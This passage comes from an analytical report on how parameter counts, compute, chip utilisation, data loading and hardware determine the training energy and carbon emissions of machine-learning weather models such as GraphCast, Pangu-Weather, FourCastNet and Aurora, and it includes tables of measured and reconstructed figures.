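Bi and colleagues considered rollout training for Pangu-Weather but decided against it, because even two steps would have doubled the memory needed and forced them to use a smaller network. They avoided the problem by using separate networks for different time steps.

### Graph networks

In a plain transformer, every weight acts once on every token, so training compute is proportional to the parameter count N multiplied by the number of tokens. A graph network has no single number of tokens. In GraphCast, some weights act on the points of the weather grid, some on the nodes of a coarser mesh, and some on the links between them, and the numbers of points, nodes and links are very different.

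Most of GraphCast's parameters belong to 16 rounds of calculation on the mesh. In each round, a small network computes a message for every link from the link's own list of numbers and the lists at its two ends. This takes 4*w*² weights. Another small network updates every node from its own list and the sum of the messages it receives, which takes 3*w*². Each round has its own weights, but within a round the same ones serve every link and every node on the globe. Adding the smaller terms and the parts that connect the mesh to the weather grid, Yu and colleagues arrive at

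$$N=(24+8d)\,w+(18+7d)\,w^2$$

for width *w* and *d* rounds. With *w* = 512 and *d* = 16, this gives 34.2 million parameters, a little below the 36.7 million that Lam and colleagues report for the original.

The formula contains no grid size, mesh size or number of levels. The arithmetic, however, depends heavily on the mesh. One forward pass through the 16 rounds takes about

$$2d\left(3w^2\times \text{nodes}+4w^2\times \text{links}\right)$$

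GraphCast's message-passing rounds take about 1.2 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOPs on its mesh of 40,962 nodes and 327,660 links, counting each direction separately. On the next coarser mesh, which has 10,242 nodes and 81,900 links, they would take a quarter of that with the same number of parameters.

The grid-to-mesh and mesh-to-grid parts add much more computation. Subramanian and colleagues used an operation-counting tool on the published GraphCast model and measured 2.97 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOPs for a single forward pass. By the standard rule, their own 204-million-parameter transformer takes about 2.6 × 10<sup>13</sup>. GraphCast does slightly more arithmetic per forecast step with less than a fifth of the parameters. It uses each parameter about 400,000 times per pass on average, compared with 64,800 for the transformer. Applying the standard rule to GraphCast with the transformer's token count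 would underestimate its compute by a factor of six.

Yu and colleagues point out that compute still rises roughly in proportion to parameter count among graph networks that share a grid and a mesh. Parameter count can therefore be used to rank different sizes of GraphCast by compute, but comparing GraphCast with another design requires counting the operations separately.

In ECMWF's AIFS, the parameter count can grow much faster than the amount of arithmetic. The model does most of its arithmetic when it converts its internal representation back to the weather grid, which has 542,080 points. The transformer in the middle works on only 10,944 points. In Yu and colleagues' versions with a width of 1,024, increasing the transformer from four layers to 16 raises the parameter count from 101 million to 252 million, but by their formulas for AIFS, the arithmetic grows by only about a fifth.

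### Parameters that do little arithmetic

Some parameters are not part of a large matrix. A network needs information about where on the globe each token lies, and one way to provide it is to learn a separate list of numbers for every position. The network adds this list to the token once, which takes almost no computation. For 64,800 tokens and a width of 1,024, the lists would contain 66 million parameters. For patches of two by two grid points, they would contain 265 million, more than the rest of a 204-million-parameter model. Subramanian and colleagues avoided learned lists for this reason and calculated positions from coordinates instead. Kaplan and colleagues had already excluded such parameters from N, along with the table that stores a list for each word, and found that this gave much cleaner scaling laws.

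Pangu-Weather has large position tables. When a transformer of its type compares two tokens, it adds a learned correction that depends on their relative position. The standard design uses one small table of corrections everywhere, but Bi and colleagues gave each band of latitude and height its own table because distances and typical weather vary with both. This increased the number of entries in the first layer from 759 to about 400,000. Training converged faster, and the amount of arithmetic did not increase because the network still adds one correction to each comparison.

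The position tables can account for most of a model's parameters. In the version of Pangu-Weather that Yu and colleagues trained, tripling the width from 96 to 288 increased the matrices ninefold and the total arithmetic about eightfold. The parameter count rose by only 18%, from 259 million to 306 million, because some 250 million parameters did not depend on the width. Their network at its default size has 276 million parameters, more than four times the roughly 64 million in each of Huawei's four otherwise similar networks, probably because the code they used stores the position tables less compactly.

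Pangu-Weather's design also weakens the link between parameter count and training compute. After the first two layers, the model merges each group of four neighbouring tokens into one and doubles the width, and it reverses this near the end. A middle layer has four times as many parameters as a layer at either end but processes only a quarter as many tokens, so both do about the same amount of arithmetic.

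Fourier operators also have many parameters relative to the computation they perform. In Yu and colleagues' versions of SFNO, an Nvidia model of this kind, a layer of width *w* has roughly 250*w*² parameters, about 20 times as many as a transformer layer of the same width. Most of SFNO's parameters apply only to waves of one length, so the network uses each of them perhaps a few hundred times per pass, instead of tens of thousands.

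### Why memory fills up

In a very large language model, the parameters are the main thing that has to fit in memory. A high-resolution weather model needs much more room for activations, the intermediate values that must be kept for the backward pass. The formula for ∂L/∂W contains *X*, the layer's input, so the chip has to store *X* for every token in every layer from the forward pass until the backward pass returns to that layer.

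How To Scale Your Model estimates that a transformer layer produces about 20 intermediate values per token for each unit of width, at two bytes each. By this rough estimate, the intermediate values for a single sample would take about 42 gigabytes of memory in the 204-million-parameter weather model, which has 16 layers and a width of 1,024. Its parameters take only 3.3 gigabytes, at the 16 bytes each that training commonly requires. The proportions are reversed in a language model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192, where the roughly 69 billion parameters take about 1,100 gigabytes and the intermediate values for a text of 4,096 tokens take 86.

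The usual ways of fitting large models into memory help less with weather models. Splitting the parameters across several chips frees only a small part of the memory used. Giving each chip fewer samples also reaches its limit quickly, because a single global map can fill a chip's memory. Subramanian and colleagues had to cut each map into pieces and place them on different GPUs, which exchange data along the edges. They used two GPUs per map for models of 115 to 304 million parameters and four for the 457-million-parameter model. Training that model on four-step rollouts would take 16 GPUs per map, or 256 for a full batch, because the GPUs have to store the intermediate values from every step.

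Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang (2026) used the same system in *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data*. They state that the memory for intermediate values is roughly proportional to the batch size, the height and width of the map on each chip, and the width of the network. They also note that each piece of the map must contain at least one whole attention window, which limits how finely the map can be cut.

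Developers can also save memory by doing more arithmetic. In gradient checkpointing, the chip keeps only some of the intermediate values and recalculates the others during the backward pass. If it recalculates everything, it in effect runs the forward pass twice, and the compute rises from six operations per parameter per token to eight. GraphCast's developers used this technique. The usual estimate of its training compute, about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPs, leaves out the recalculation, so the actual figure may be up to a third higher.

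GraphCast's memory needs also explain why it has so few parameters. Storing 512 numbers for each of its 1,038,240 grid points takes about 1.1 gigabytes at two bytes per number, almost twice what all its parameters need during training. The network produces many such sets of numbers. Lam and colleagues say they chose the model's size "to keep the memory footprint tractable" and that it was the largest they could practically fit. They also tried giving it a third past state as input, but the improvement did not justify the extra memory.

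## From arithmetic to electricity and emissions

Two weather models that take the same number of FLOPs to train can use very different amounts of electricity, and the same amount of electricity can cause very different emissions. Estimating emissions means converting FLOPs to device-hours, device-hours to energy, and energy to emissions. Parameter count affects the estimate only through the FLOPs, so variation in these conversions weakens its link to energy use and emissions.

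### Three formulas

The number of device-hours, *H*, depends on the training compute *C*, the chip's peak speed *F* in FLOPs per second, and the utilisation *u*:

$$H=\frac{C}{3600\times F\times u}$$

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Nvidia (2022) gives a peak of 312 trillion FLOPs per second for 16-bit arithmetic on its A100 chip. At 40% utilisation, 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs therefore take about 220 device-hours.

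The energy *E*, in kilowatt-hours, is

$$E=H\times P\times \mathrm{PUE}$$

where *P* is the average power per device in kilowatts, including its share of the server's ordinary processors and memory. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the energy used by the whole data centre divided by the energy used by its computers. At a PUE of 1.5, cooling, power supply and lighting add half a kilowatt-hour to every one that the computers use.

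The emissions *M* are

$$M=E\times I+H\times m$$

where *I* is the carbon intensity of the electricity and *m* is the share of the hardware's embodied emissions that falls on each hour of use.

People who trained a model don't need the first formula, because the computer centre's job records show the device-hours, and they can get *P* from power sensors in the chips. Outsiders usually have neither the records nor the sensor readings. According to *The environmental impact of ICT*, most published footprints start from GPU-hours and take the power from the chip's specifications. For most models on Hugging Face, Wang and colleagues had to estimate the hours from the FLOPs, which requires guessing the chip's actual speed.

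### How much of the peak a chip reaches

That guess can be badly wrong for weather models. Yu and colleagues measured how fast five designs trained on Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, and the last two columns of the table follow from those speeds.

| Model | Speed (trillion FLOPs per second) | Peak used for comparison | Reported utilisation | Utilisation at half that peak | Device-hours per 10<sup>20</sup> FLOPs |
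|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 368 | 989 | 37.2% | 74% | 75 |
| AIFS | 33.7 | 1,979 | 1.70% | 3.4% | 820 |
| GraphCast | 10.15 | 989 | 1.03% | 2.1% | 2,700 |
| Pangu-Weather | 3.25 | 989 | 0.33% | 0.66% | 8,500 |
| SFNO | 0.215 | 989 | 0.022% | 0.043% | 129,000 |

The reported percentages are probably too low for most of these models. Nvidia marks both peaks with an asterisk on its product page, and *H100* (2026), a guide to the chip from the university computing service Tübingen ML Cloud, explains that such figures assume sparsity. This feature doubles the chip's speed when half the entries in a matrix are zero in a regular pattern. Ordinary training uses full matrices, so the appropriate peaks would be about 495 trillion operations per second for the 32-bit models and 990 trillion for AIFS, which ran in 16-bit arithmetic.

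Even the halved peaks may not suit every model. Aurora's 74% is suspiciously high for a complete training program, given that Subramanian and colleagues reached 40% with a plain transformer. If Aurora ran partly in 16-bit arithmetic, the right peak without sparsity is 989 trillion, and 37.2% is about right. GraphCast's percentage may instead be too low. The 32-bit peak in the table applies to TF32, a shortened number format for the chip's matrix units, while ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has a peak of only 67 trillion. If GraphCast used the ordinary format, it reached 15% of that peak. The measured speeds are more useful than any of these percentages, because device-hours depend only on the speed, *F* times *u*.

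By that measure Aurora performs 36 times as much arithmetic per hour as GraphCast, even though Aurora's standard version has about 35 times as many parameters. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to memory. An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its main memory, so to reach 495 trillion FLOPs per second it must perform about 150 operations for every byte it reads. Large matrix multiplications in a transformer can reach that ratio. GraphCast's message passing does comparatively little arithmetic on the data it reads, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data.

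Yu and colleagues' training run seems to have been about as fast as Google DeepMind's original GraphCast run, although they had to rewrite much of the training program, which might have slowed it. Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026) report in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* that the original run took 28 days on 32 TPUs. For a total of about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOPs, that is about 13 trillion FLOPs per second on each chip.

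### Waiting for data

The very low speeds of Pangu-Weather and SFNO came mostly from another cause, the software that supplied the data. When Yu and colleagues replaced the ERA5 data with synthetic data, which the program does not have to fetch from storage, Pangu-Weather's speed rose tenfold to 33.5 trillion FLOPs per second and SFNO's rose 44-fold to 9.56 trillion. Pangu-Weather then matched AIFS and SFNO nearly matched GraphCast, though both were still far slower than Aurora. SFNO's 0.022% is therefore a poor guide to how the model would run elsewhere.

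This problem is hard to avoid with weather data because each training example is so large. With 69 values at each grid point, as in Yu and colleagues' evaluation, one state takes up about 290 megabytes at four bytes per number. Each example needs at least two states, so a batch of 16 takes up at least 9 gigabytes. By comparison, a 4,096-token training example for a language model takes up about 16 kilobytes.

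The arrangement of the files can matter as much as the volume of data. Dainelli and colleagues describe a case from AI4Land, a model trained on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona. The program had to open around ninety files for every training example, which left the GPUs idle for most of each step. Combining the same data, bit for bit, into fewer, larger files cut the number to nine. The engineer responsible projected that this would shorten a full training run from 54 hours to 1.3, but nobody had yet confirmed this with a full run. Parallel efficiency across eight processes also rose from 69% to 86%.

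Loading satellite images causes similar delays. In *Optimizing Cloud-to-GPU Throughput for Deep Learning With Earth Observation Data*, Zaytar, Robinson and colleagues (2025) found that standard data-loading software could not keep modern GPUs busy when it read images directly from cloud storage. Better settings made loading 20 times faster from the cloud and four times faster from a local disk.

Faster data loading cuts energy use by a smaller proportion than training time, because a chip draws less power while waiting for data than while computing. A 40-fold cut in training time from faster loading would therefore cut electricity use by less than 40-fold. Determining how much power a chip draws during real weather-model training requires measuring it.

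### Measurements of FourCastNet

In *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training*, Huber, Kieckhefen and colleagues (2025) measured the energy used to train the original version of Nvidia's FourCastNet at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They trained it on 20 ERA5 variables from 1979 to 2015. The first stage, pre-training, consisted of 80 passes through the data with forecasts six hours ahead. A program called perun read the power draw of each server's GPUs, processors and memory every second. The totals exclude cooling and, on the H100 servers, memory, which used very little energy.

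In the runs below, the batch size is the same for both types of chip at each chip count.

| Chips | Batch size | Running time (hours) | Device-hours | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 A100 | 16 | 139.9 | 560 | 120.7 |
| 4 H100 | 16 | 105.3 | 421 | 115.6 |
| 16 A100 | 16 | 43.3 | 693 | 144.9 |
| 16 H100 | 16 | 32.3 | 516 | 145.3 |
| 32 A100 | 32 | 28.4 | 909 | 175.7 |
| 32 H100 | 32 | 20.7 | 663 | 174.3 |

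Training took 25 to 27% less time on the H100s than on the A100s (Huber and colleagues quote 25 to 30%), but energy use differed by less than 5%. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 3.2 times the A100's speed on matrix arithmetic, so if arithmetic had been the bottleneck, training time should have fallen by more than two-thirds. The power readings also suggest that the chips were often waiting. The A100s' power draw swung widely and repeatedly fell to a baseline, which Huber and colleagues suspect was largely due to data loading. The H100s' power draw was higher and steadier.

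Training on more chips at once also used more energy. With the batch size fixed at 64, going from 16 to 64 A100s cut the training time from 41 hours to 16 but raised energy use from 136 to 195 kilowatt-hours. Each chip had less work per step and spent a larger share of its time exchanging results. Device-hours rose by 59%, but energy rose by only 43% because each chip drew slightly less power. Both runs used the same number of parameters and passes through the data, so neither parameter count nor training compute could have predicted the difference.

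Most of these figures come from single runs because repeating them would have been expensive. Huber and colleagues repeated one shorter set-up three times and measured 52 ± 2 kilowatt-hours, so random variation is small compared with the 43% increase. The figures cover only pre-training. Fine-tuning, with 50 passes and two-step forecasts, generally took more energy than pre-training, so the 121 kilowatt-hours for four A100s is less than half what complete training would need.

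### Measured power and guessed power

Energy use rose roughly in proportion to device-hours across all the FourCastNet runs. The A100 servers used 0.18 to 0.24 kilowatt-hours per device-hour, and the H100 servers used 0.26 to 0.28. But the same A100s used 0.26 to 0.32 when Huber and colleagues trained ResNet50, a network that classifies photographs. A conversion factor measured on one kind of network can therefore be wrong by more than half for another.

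Without measurements, people estimate electricity use from a chip's thermal design power, the heat its cooling system must remove under sustained load. Colfescu and colleagues multiply this rated power by 0.7, assuming the chip runs somewhat below its limit. They use a rated power of 400 watts for the A100, which gives 0.28 kilowatt-hours per device-hour. For the 560 device-hours of the four-chip FourCastNet run, the estimate would be 157 kilowatt-hours, 30% above the measured 121.

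Colfescu and colleagues call their estimates of forecasting energy lower bounds, because the chip's rated power leaves out the rest of the server and the cooling. For this training run, however, the rule gives a higher figure than the measured energy use of the chips, processors and memory combined. Adding cooling at an average data centre would bring the measured total to about 190 kilowatt-hours, making the rule's estimate too low. The two errors partly cancel, so the rule is good enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it can't distinguish two models whose energy use differs by 30%.

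Applying the rule to the H100 requires knowing the exact version. Nvidia lists up to 700 watts for the standard server module and 350 to 400 watts for a card with 94 gigabytes of memory. Huber and colleagues say their chips have 94 gigabytes of memory but do not state a power rating. The rule gives 0.25 to 0.28 kilowatt-hours per device-hour with the card's rating, close to the measurement, but 0.49 with the module's, nearly twice as much.

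The factor of 0.7 is unrelated to FLOP utilisation, the share of a chip's possible arithmetic that it actually performs. A chip that constantly moves data may draw a lot of power while doing 1% of its possible arithmetic. The "GPU utilisation" reported by Nvidia's monitoring program is different again. It measures how much the chip is in use, which Dainelli and colleagues put at 30 to 60% in typical training. Using that percentage as FLOP utilisation in the formula for device-hours could underestimate GraphCast's training time by a factor of 15 or more.

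Lannelongue, Grealey and Inouye (2020), in *Green Algorithms*, use a more detailed formula that counts memory separately:

$$E=0.001\times t\times(n_cP_cu_c+n_mP_m)\times\mathrm{PUE}$$

Here *t* is the running time in hours, *n<sub>c</sub>* the number of processor cores or GPUs, *P<sub>c</sub>* the rated power of each in watts, and *u<sub>c</sub>* the fraction of the time each is busy. The memory term is the number of gigabytes reserved, *n<sub>m</sub>*, times 0.3725 watts per gigabyte. It uses reserved memory because that memory draws power whether or not the program fills it. When *u<sub>c</sub>* is unknown, Lannelongue and colleagues assume 100%, which tends to make the result too high.

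*Generate the Forest before the Trees* (2025), which presents a network for adding detail to coarse climate data, assumes an even higher figure of 0.8125 kilowatts per A100, excluding cooling. This is twice the chip's rating, so it presumably includes a share of the power drawn by a server at full load. It is 3.4 to 4.5 times what the Karlsruhe servers drew per chip while training FourCastNet.

Free tools make much of this guesswork unnecessary. CodeCarbon, CarbonTracker and perun record energy use during a run, while the Green Algorithms calculator and its version for supercomputers, GreenAlgorithms4HPC, estimate it from details of the job.

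These methods cover one run at a time. To include failed attempts and tests of different settings, Lannelongue and colleagues multiply the result by a "pragmatic scaling factor". Dainelli and colleagues infer from the spending of three AI companies that this factor could be between four and ten. Research on many models at once can use far more than ten times the energy of one run. Yu and colleagues used over 430,000 GPU-hours to compare five designs. If their H100s drew as much power as those in Karlsruhe, this took about 116,000 kilowatt-hours excluding cooling, nearly a thousand times as much as pre-training FourCastNet once.

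### From kilowatt-hours to carbon dioxide

The measured 121 kilowatt-hours for FourCastNet become 133 in a data centre with a PUE of 1.1, and 190 at 1.57, the global average that Dainelli and colleagues give. Operators usually publish PUE as a yearly average for a whole site, so it does not reflect conditions during a particular run.

Lannelongue and colleagues list carbon intensities for 2020 of 19 grams per kilowatt-hour in Switzerland, which gets much of its electricity from hydropower, and 880 in Australia, which relied mainly on coal and gas. Pre-training FourCastNet takes 190 kilowatt-hours, which would cause 3.6 kilograms of emissions on the Swiss grid, about as much as driving an average European car 21 kilometres, and 167 kilograms on the Australian grid, equivalent to about 950 kilometres. The world average in their data was 475 grams per kilowatt-hour. *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs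 for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems* (2025) gives 460 grams for 2025, which suggests that the average has hardly changed. At 460 grams, the run would emit about 87 kilograms.

Dainelli and colleagues cite a finding that the same experiment can cause up to 30 times more emissions on one electricity grid than on another. The difference comes entirely from how power stations generate the electricity. Burning coal releases carbon dioxide with every kilowatt-hour, while hydroelectric and nuclear stations cause most of their small emissions during construction and fuel supply. The ratio depends on which grids are compared, and between the Swiss and Australian figures it is 46. Carbon intensity also changes through the day as the mix of power stations changes, so a yearly average can be wrong for a run that lasts a few hours, though this matters less for training that lasts weeks.

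Training location can therefore affect emissions more than most differences in model size. Training a model in Switzerland with ten times the electricity FourCastNet needs would still cause less than a quarter of the emissions of training FourCastNet in Australia.

Weather datasets are unusually large, so the emissions from storing them can be significant. Lannelongue and colleagues leave storage out because disks draw little power compared with memory, which is reasonable for most computing. FourCastNet's 37 years of data, at one state every six hours, take up about 4.5 terabytes. Dainelli and colleagues put the emissions from storing data at around 10 kilograms per terabyte per year, so keeping this dataset for two years would emit about as much as pre-training the model once on average electricity. Many projects can share one copy, which reduces the emissions attributable to each model.

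### Emissions from making the hardware

Embodied emissions come from manufacturing, transporting and disposing of the hardware. The usual method divides the total by the hardware's lifetime hours of use, then assigns each project a share based on the hours it used. Colfescu and colleagues cite Nvidia's figure of 1,312 kilograms for a board with eight H100s, or 164 kilograms per chip. If a chip runs continuously for four years, this comes to 4.7 grams per device-hour.

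The FourCastNet run on four H100s took 421 device-hours, so its share of the emissions from manufacturing the chips would be about 2 kilograms. This adds just over 1% to the emissions from electricity on the Australian grid and 57% on the Swiss grid. If the chips sat idle for half of their four-year life, the hardware would account for more emissions than the electricity on the Swiss grid. The estimate leaves out the rest of the server and the building, so the true share is higher.

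Embodied emissions rise in proportion to device-hours, even when the chips are waiting for data and drawing little power. Slow data loading therefore increases emissions by a larger percentage on a clean grid, where hardware makes up more of the footprint. Colfescu and colleagues report that including the hardware raised the total emissions of one physics-based, kilometre-scale climate simulation by a factor of about 1.6.

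## What the main weather models cost to train

Training each of the best-known weather models used between about 40 and 62,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Almost all of these figures are estimates because, as Colfescu and colleagues found, none of the developers had published a measurement. Most papers do report the number of chips and the training time, which is enough to estimate the energy roughly.

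### Chips, hours and kilowatt-hours

Many of the training times below come from *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information and its Impact* (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed twelve leading weather and climate models as part of a study of global inequality. The smallest model, from *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (Keisler, 2022), is a graph network that Keisler, the paper's only author, trained on a single chip.

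Colfescu and colleagues used their rule of 0.7 times a chip's rated power to reconstruct the training energy of three models. They assumed 400 watts for the A100, 300 for the older V100 and 192 for Google's TPU v4. Pangu-Weather consists of four networks, each of which took 16 days (384 hours) on 192 V100s, so its total is

$$4\times 192\times 384\ \text{h}\times 0.3\ \text{kW}\times 0.7\approx 62{,}000\ \text{kWh}$$

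The same method gives about 2,900 kilowatt-hours for GraphCast and 37 for Keisler's model. The other reconstructed figures in the table are new calculations by this method, not published estimates. Aurora trained on 32 A100s for 2.5 weeks, or 13,440 device-hours, which works out to about 3,800 kilowatt-hours.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Chips | Training time | Device-hours | Energy (kWh) | Basis |
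|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler | 6.7 | 1 A100 | 5.5 days | 132 | 37 | Reconstructed |
| Subramanian and colleagues, medium | 204 | 32 A100 | 6 hours | 192 | 54 | Reconstructed |
| FourCastNet, pre-training only | – | 4 A100 | 5.8 days | 560 | 121 | Measured |
| FourCastNet, original run | – | 64 A100 | 16 hours | 1,024 | 290 | Reconstructed |
| GenCast | – | 32 TPU v5 | 5 days | 3,840 | 520 | Reconstructed |
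| Subramanian and colleagues, largest | 1,240 | 64 A100 | 3.3 days | 5,070 | 1,400 | Reconstructed |
| GraphCast | 36.7 | 32 TPU v4 | 28 days | 21,504 | 2,900 | Reconstructed |
| AIFS | 255 | 64 A100 | 7 days | 10,752 | 3,000 | Reconstructed |
| Aurora | 1,300 | 32 A100 | 17.5 days | 13,440 | 3,800 | Reconstructed |
| AIFS-CRPS | – | 64, then 128 H100 | 4 + 7 days | 27,648 | 13,500 | Reconstructed |
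| FourCastNet 3 | – | 1,024, then 512, then 256 H100 | 78 + 15 + 8 hours | 89,600 | 44,000 | Reconstructed |
| Pangu-Weather | 256 | 192 V100 | 4 × 16 days | 294,912 | 62,000 | Reconstructed |
| FengWu, FuXi, NeuralGCM | – | – | – | – | – | Missing |

GenCast is Google DeepMind's ensemble model, AIFS-CRPS is the ensemble version of ECMWF's AIFS, and FourCastNet 3 is Nvidia's 2025 successor to FourCastNet. The parameter counts for Aurora and AIFS come from Yu and colleagues. A dash in that column means neither they nor the survey lists a count.

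Some of the largest weather models are not in the table. Subramanian and colleagues cite AERIS, from Argonne National Laboratory, and the ORBIT models, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as examples of a growth in size that has reached the order of 100 billion parameters. The survey covers none of them, and Colfescu and colleagues did not reconstruct their training energy. (ORBIT-2 adds detail to coarse weather and climate data, so it would not be directly comparable anyway.)

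### How far to trust the estimates

FourCastNet is the only model here whose estimated training energy can be checked against a measurement. Researchers at Karlsruhe measured 121 kilowatt-hours for less than half of the complete training, so a full run would need more than 240. The method gives 290 kilowatt-hours for Nvidia's original run, which is consistent with the measurement. This is some support for using the method on A100s, although the two runs used different numbers of chips.

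Training the same network faster, on more chips, can take far more device-hours. In *FourCastNet*, Kurth and Mardani (2022) report training it in 67.4 minutes on 3,072 A100s. That is about 3,450 device-hours, more than three times as many as the 16-hour run, and about 970 kilowatt-hours by the same method. The training recipes may have differed, but training at this scale probably loses some efficiency. On 3,808 chips, their system reached 11.9% of its theoretical peak.

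The estimates for H100s are less certain. Training FourCastNet 3 took 44,000 kilowatt-hours if calculated at the chips' rated power of 700 watts, but only about 24,000 at the rate the Karlsruhe team measured on their H100 servers. GenCast's figure is the least reliable in the table. Colfescu and colleagues say that GenCast's developers published no training cost in a form they could reconstruct, yet the survey lists five days on 32 TPU v5 chips. They also found no published power rating for that chip, so the estimate of 520 kilowatt-hours is based on the TPU v4's rating. The sources differ only slightly for Pangu-Weather. Bi and colleagues give around 15 days per network in their preprint, which would lower the total to 58,000 kilowatt-hours.

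The reconstructed energy figures, which leave out cooling, are accurate enough to distinguish Keisler's model from Pangu-Weather, but not GraphCast from AIFS or Aurora. GraphCast took 60% more device-hours to train than Aurora, and its estimated energy use is lower only because its TPU v4 chips have less than half the rated power of Aurora's A100s.

Even the largest of these figures is small by the standards of language models. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 21 times as much energy as training all four Pangu-Weather networks and more than 400 times as much as training GraphCast. In *Defining error accumulation in ML atmospheric simulators* (2024), Parthipan, Anand and colleagues nevertheless call training emissions the main negative impact of the field's work, and give GraphCast's four weeks on 32 TPUs as their example. At the world average of 460 grams of emissions per kilowatt-hour,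 powering GraphCast's chips emitted about 1.3 tonnes, roughly what an average European car emits over 7,600 kilometres. The same calculation gives about 28 tonnes for Pangu-Weather. No single run in the table is large, so if training emissions are a serious problem in weather forecasting, it must be because of the number of runs.

### Energy compared with parameter count

Seven rows in the table have both a parameter count and an energy figure. In 16 of the 21 pairs they form, the model with more parameters also used more energy, so ranking models' energy use by parameter count works better than chance. However, six of those 16 pairs include Keisler's tiny model, and without it the pattern holds in 10 of 15 pairs.

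Parameter count is a much worse guide to training energy. Training took about 0.26 kilowatt-hours per million parameters for the 204-million-parameter transformer and about 240 for Pangu-Weather, roughly 900 times as much. AIFS and Pangu-Weather have almost the same number of parameters, but Pangu-Weather took about 20 times as much energy to train.

Aurora is the most striking exception, with five times as many parameters as Pangu-Weather but about a sixteenth of the training energy. Training even one of Pangu-Weather's four networks, with roughly 64 million parameters, took four times as much energy as training Aurora. Much of the difference comes from the length of training. Bi and colleagues trained each network for 100 passes through about four decades of hourly data, or more than 30 million examples counting repeats. They also used older chips, and Pangu-Weather's design makes poor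 use of a chip's speed. In Yu and colleagues' tests, Aurora performed 11 times as much arithmetic per hour as Pangu-Weather, even with data-loading delays excluded.

This comparison slightly understates the energy used to train Aurora. According to Dainelli and colleagues, the 2.5 weeks cover only pre-training, after which the developers fine-tuned the model for air quality, ocean waves, cyclone tracks and weather on a finer grid. But fine-tuning would have had to use about 15 times as much energy as pre-training to make up the difference.

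Models of the same type can also need very different amounts of compute and energy to train. GraphCast and Keisler's model are both graph networks, and GraphCast has 5.5 times as many parameters, but training it took 163 times as many device-hours and 78 times as much energy. The main reason is resolution. Keisler's one-degree grid has 65,160 points, a sixteenth of GraphCast's, and the mesh on which the network does most of its processing has 5,882 nodes instead of 40,962. Keisler's model also predicts 78 values per point, compared with GraphCast's 227, and spent the first 3.5 of its 5.5 days of training on coarser two-degree data. Almost none of these choices affects the parameter count.

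### Newer versions of the same models

Training compute has risen steeply in some model families. FourCastNet 3 took almost 90 times as many device-hours as the original FourCastNet, on faster chips. Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) wrote in *FourCastNet* that they expected the model "to be only trained once". That may be true of the 2022 network, but Nvidia has since trained successors.

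ECMWF's ensemble model, AIFS-CRPS, took 2.6 times as many device-hours to train as the original AIFS, which produces a single forecast. It also trained on H100s instead of A100s, so the reconstructed energy is about 4.5 times as high. Part of the increase probably comes from scoring the ensemble's spread, which requires more than one forecast for each training example. Each additional forecast adds a forward and backward pass, even if the number of parameters stays the same.

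Subramanian and colleagues say that the training costs of weather models are increasing rapidly. The table only partly supports this, because its highest entry is from 2022 and one of its lowest is from 2026.

### GraphCast and a transformer of similar skill

Subramanian and colleagues trained the cheap 2026 model, a 204-million-parameter transformer. In tests on weather from 2020, its errors were about the same as GraphCast's, though GraphCast was slightly more accurate at longer lead times. The two papers give enough detail to explain the difference in training cost.

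| | GraphCast | Transformer | GraphCast relative to transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 36.7 million | 204 million | 0.18 |
| FLOPs per forward pass | 2.97 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 1.1 |
| Forecast steps in training | 12.1 million | about 750,000 | 16 |
| Total training FLOPs | about 10<sup>21</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 17 |
| FLOPs per device-hour | 4.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 0.15 |
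| Device-hours | 21,504 | 192 | 112 |
| Energy (kWh) | 2,900 | 54 | 54 |

GraphCast took 112 times as many device-hours. Device-hours are the total arithmetic divided by the arithmetic done per device-hour, so this gap splits into two factors:

$$\frac{21{,}504}{192}\approx\frac{10^{21}}{6\times10^{19}}\times\frac{3.1\times10^{17}}{4.7\times10^{16}}\approx 17\times 6.7$$

GraphCast needed about 17 times more arithmetic, and its chips did about 6.7 times less arithmetic per hour.

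The 17-fold difference comes almost entirely from the length of training, since a forward pass takes nearly the same amount of arithmetic in both networks. GraphCast's 300,000 single-step updates, with 32 examples each, make 9.6 million forecast steps, and the rollouts at the end of training add the equivalent of another 2.5 million. The transformer trained on about 750,000 forecast steps, calculated from its FLOPs by the standard rule, which is little more than two passes through the training data. GraphCast might not have been able to stop as early. These figures are consistent with Clare's impression that graph networks need more training than transformers, but one pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule.

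Subramanian and colleagues attribute the difference in speed to the memory limits of graph operations and to gradient checkpointing, which repeats some of the arithmetic. Counting the repeated arithmetic would shift some of the gap from speed to arithmetic, giving about 22 times more arithmetic at one-fifth the speed, but the overall factor would still be 112.

Several other things differ between the two training runs:

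- **Hardware.** GraphCast trained on TPU v4 chips and the transformer on A100s, which Subramanian and colleagues consider a comparable generation. Because the TPU has a much lower power rating, the gap in energy is 54-fold, about half the gap in device-hours.
- **Rollouts.** GraphCast's rollouts reached 12 steps. The version of the transformer that matched it used four steps, in the last 5% of training only. With eight steps, which brought it closer to GraphCast at long lead times, the 17-fold gap in arithmetic shrinks to about 12-fold.
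- **Output.** GraphCast predicts 227 values at each grid point and the transformer 71, so GraphCast's users get a fuller description of the atmosphere.
- **Date.** Subramanian and colleagues worked about four years later. They could borrow settings from earlier studies of weather transformers, and they had GraphCast's own forecasts to compare with.

None of these differences comes close to explaining a 112-fold gap by itself, and the last one cannot be quantified. But they keep the comparison from being a clean test of graph networks against transformers. It is a much clearer test of parameter count, since the transformer would have cost five or six times as much to train as GraphCast if cost had followed parameter count.

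### Failed runs and experiments

The figures so far cover only the training runs that produced the published models. Developers first try out designs and settings, and some attempts fail. They rarely report how much computing this takes.

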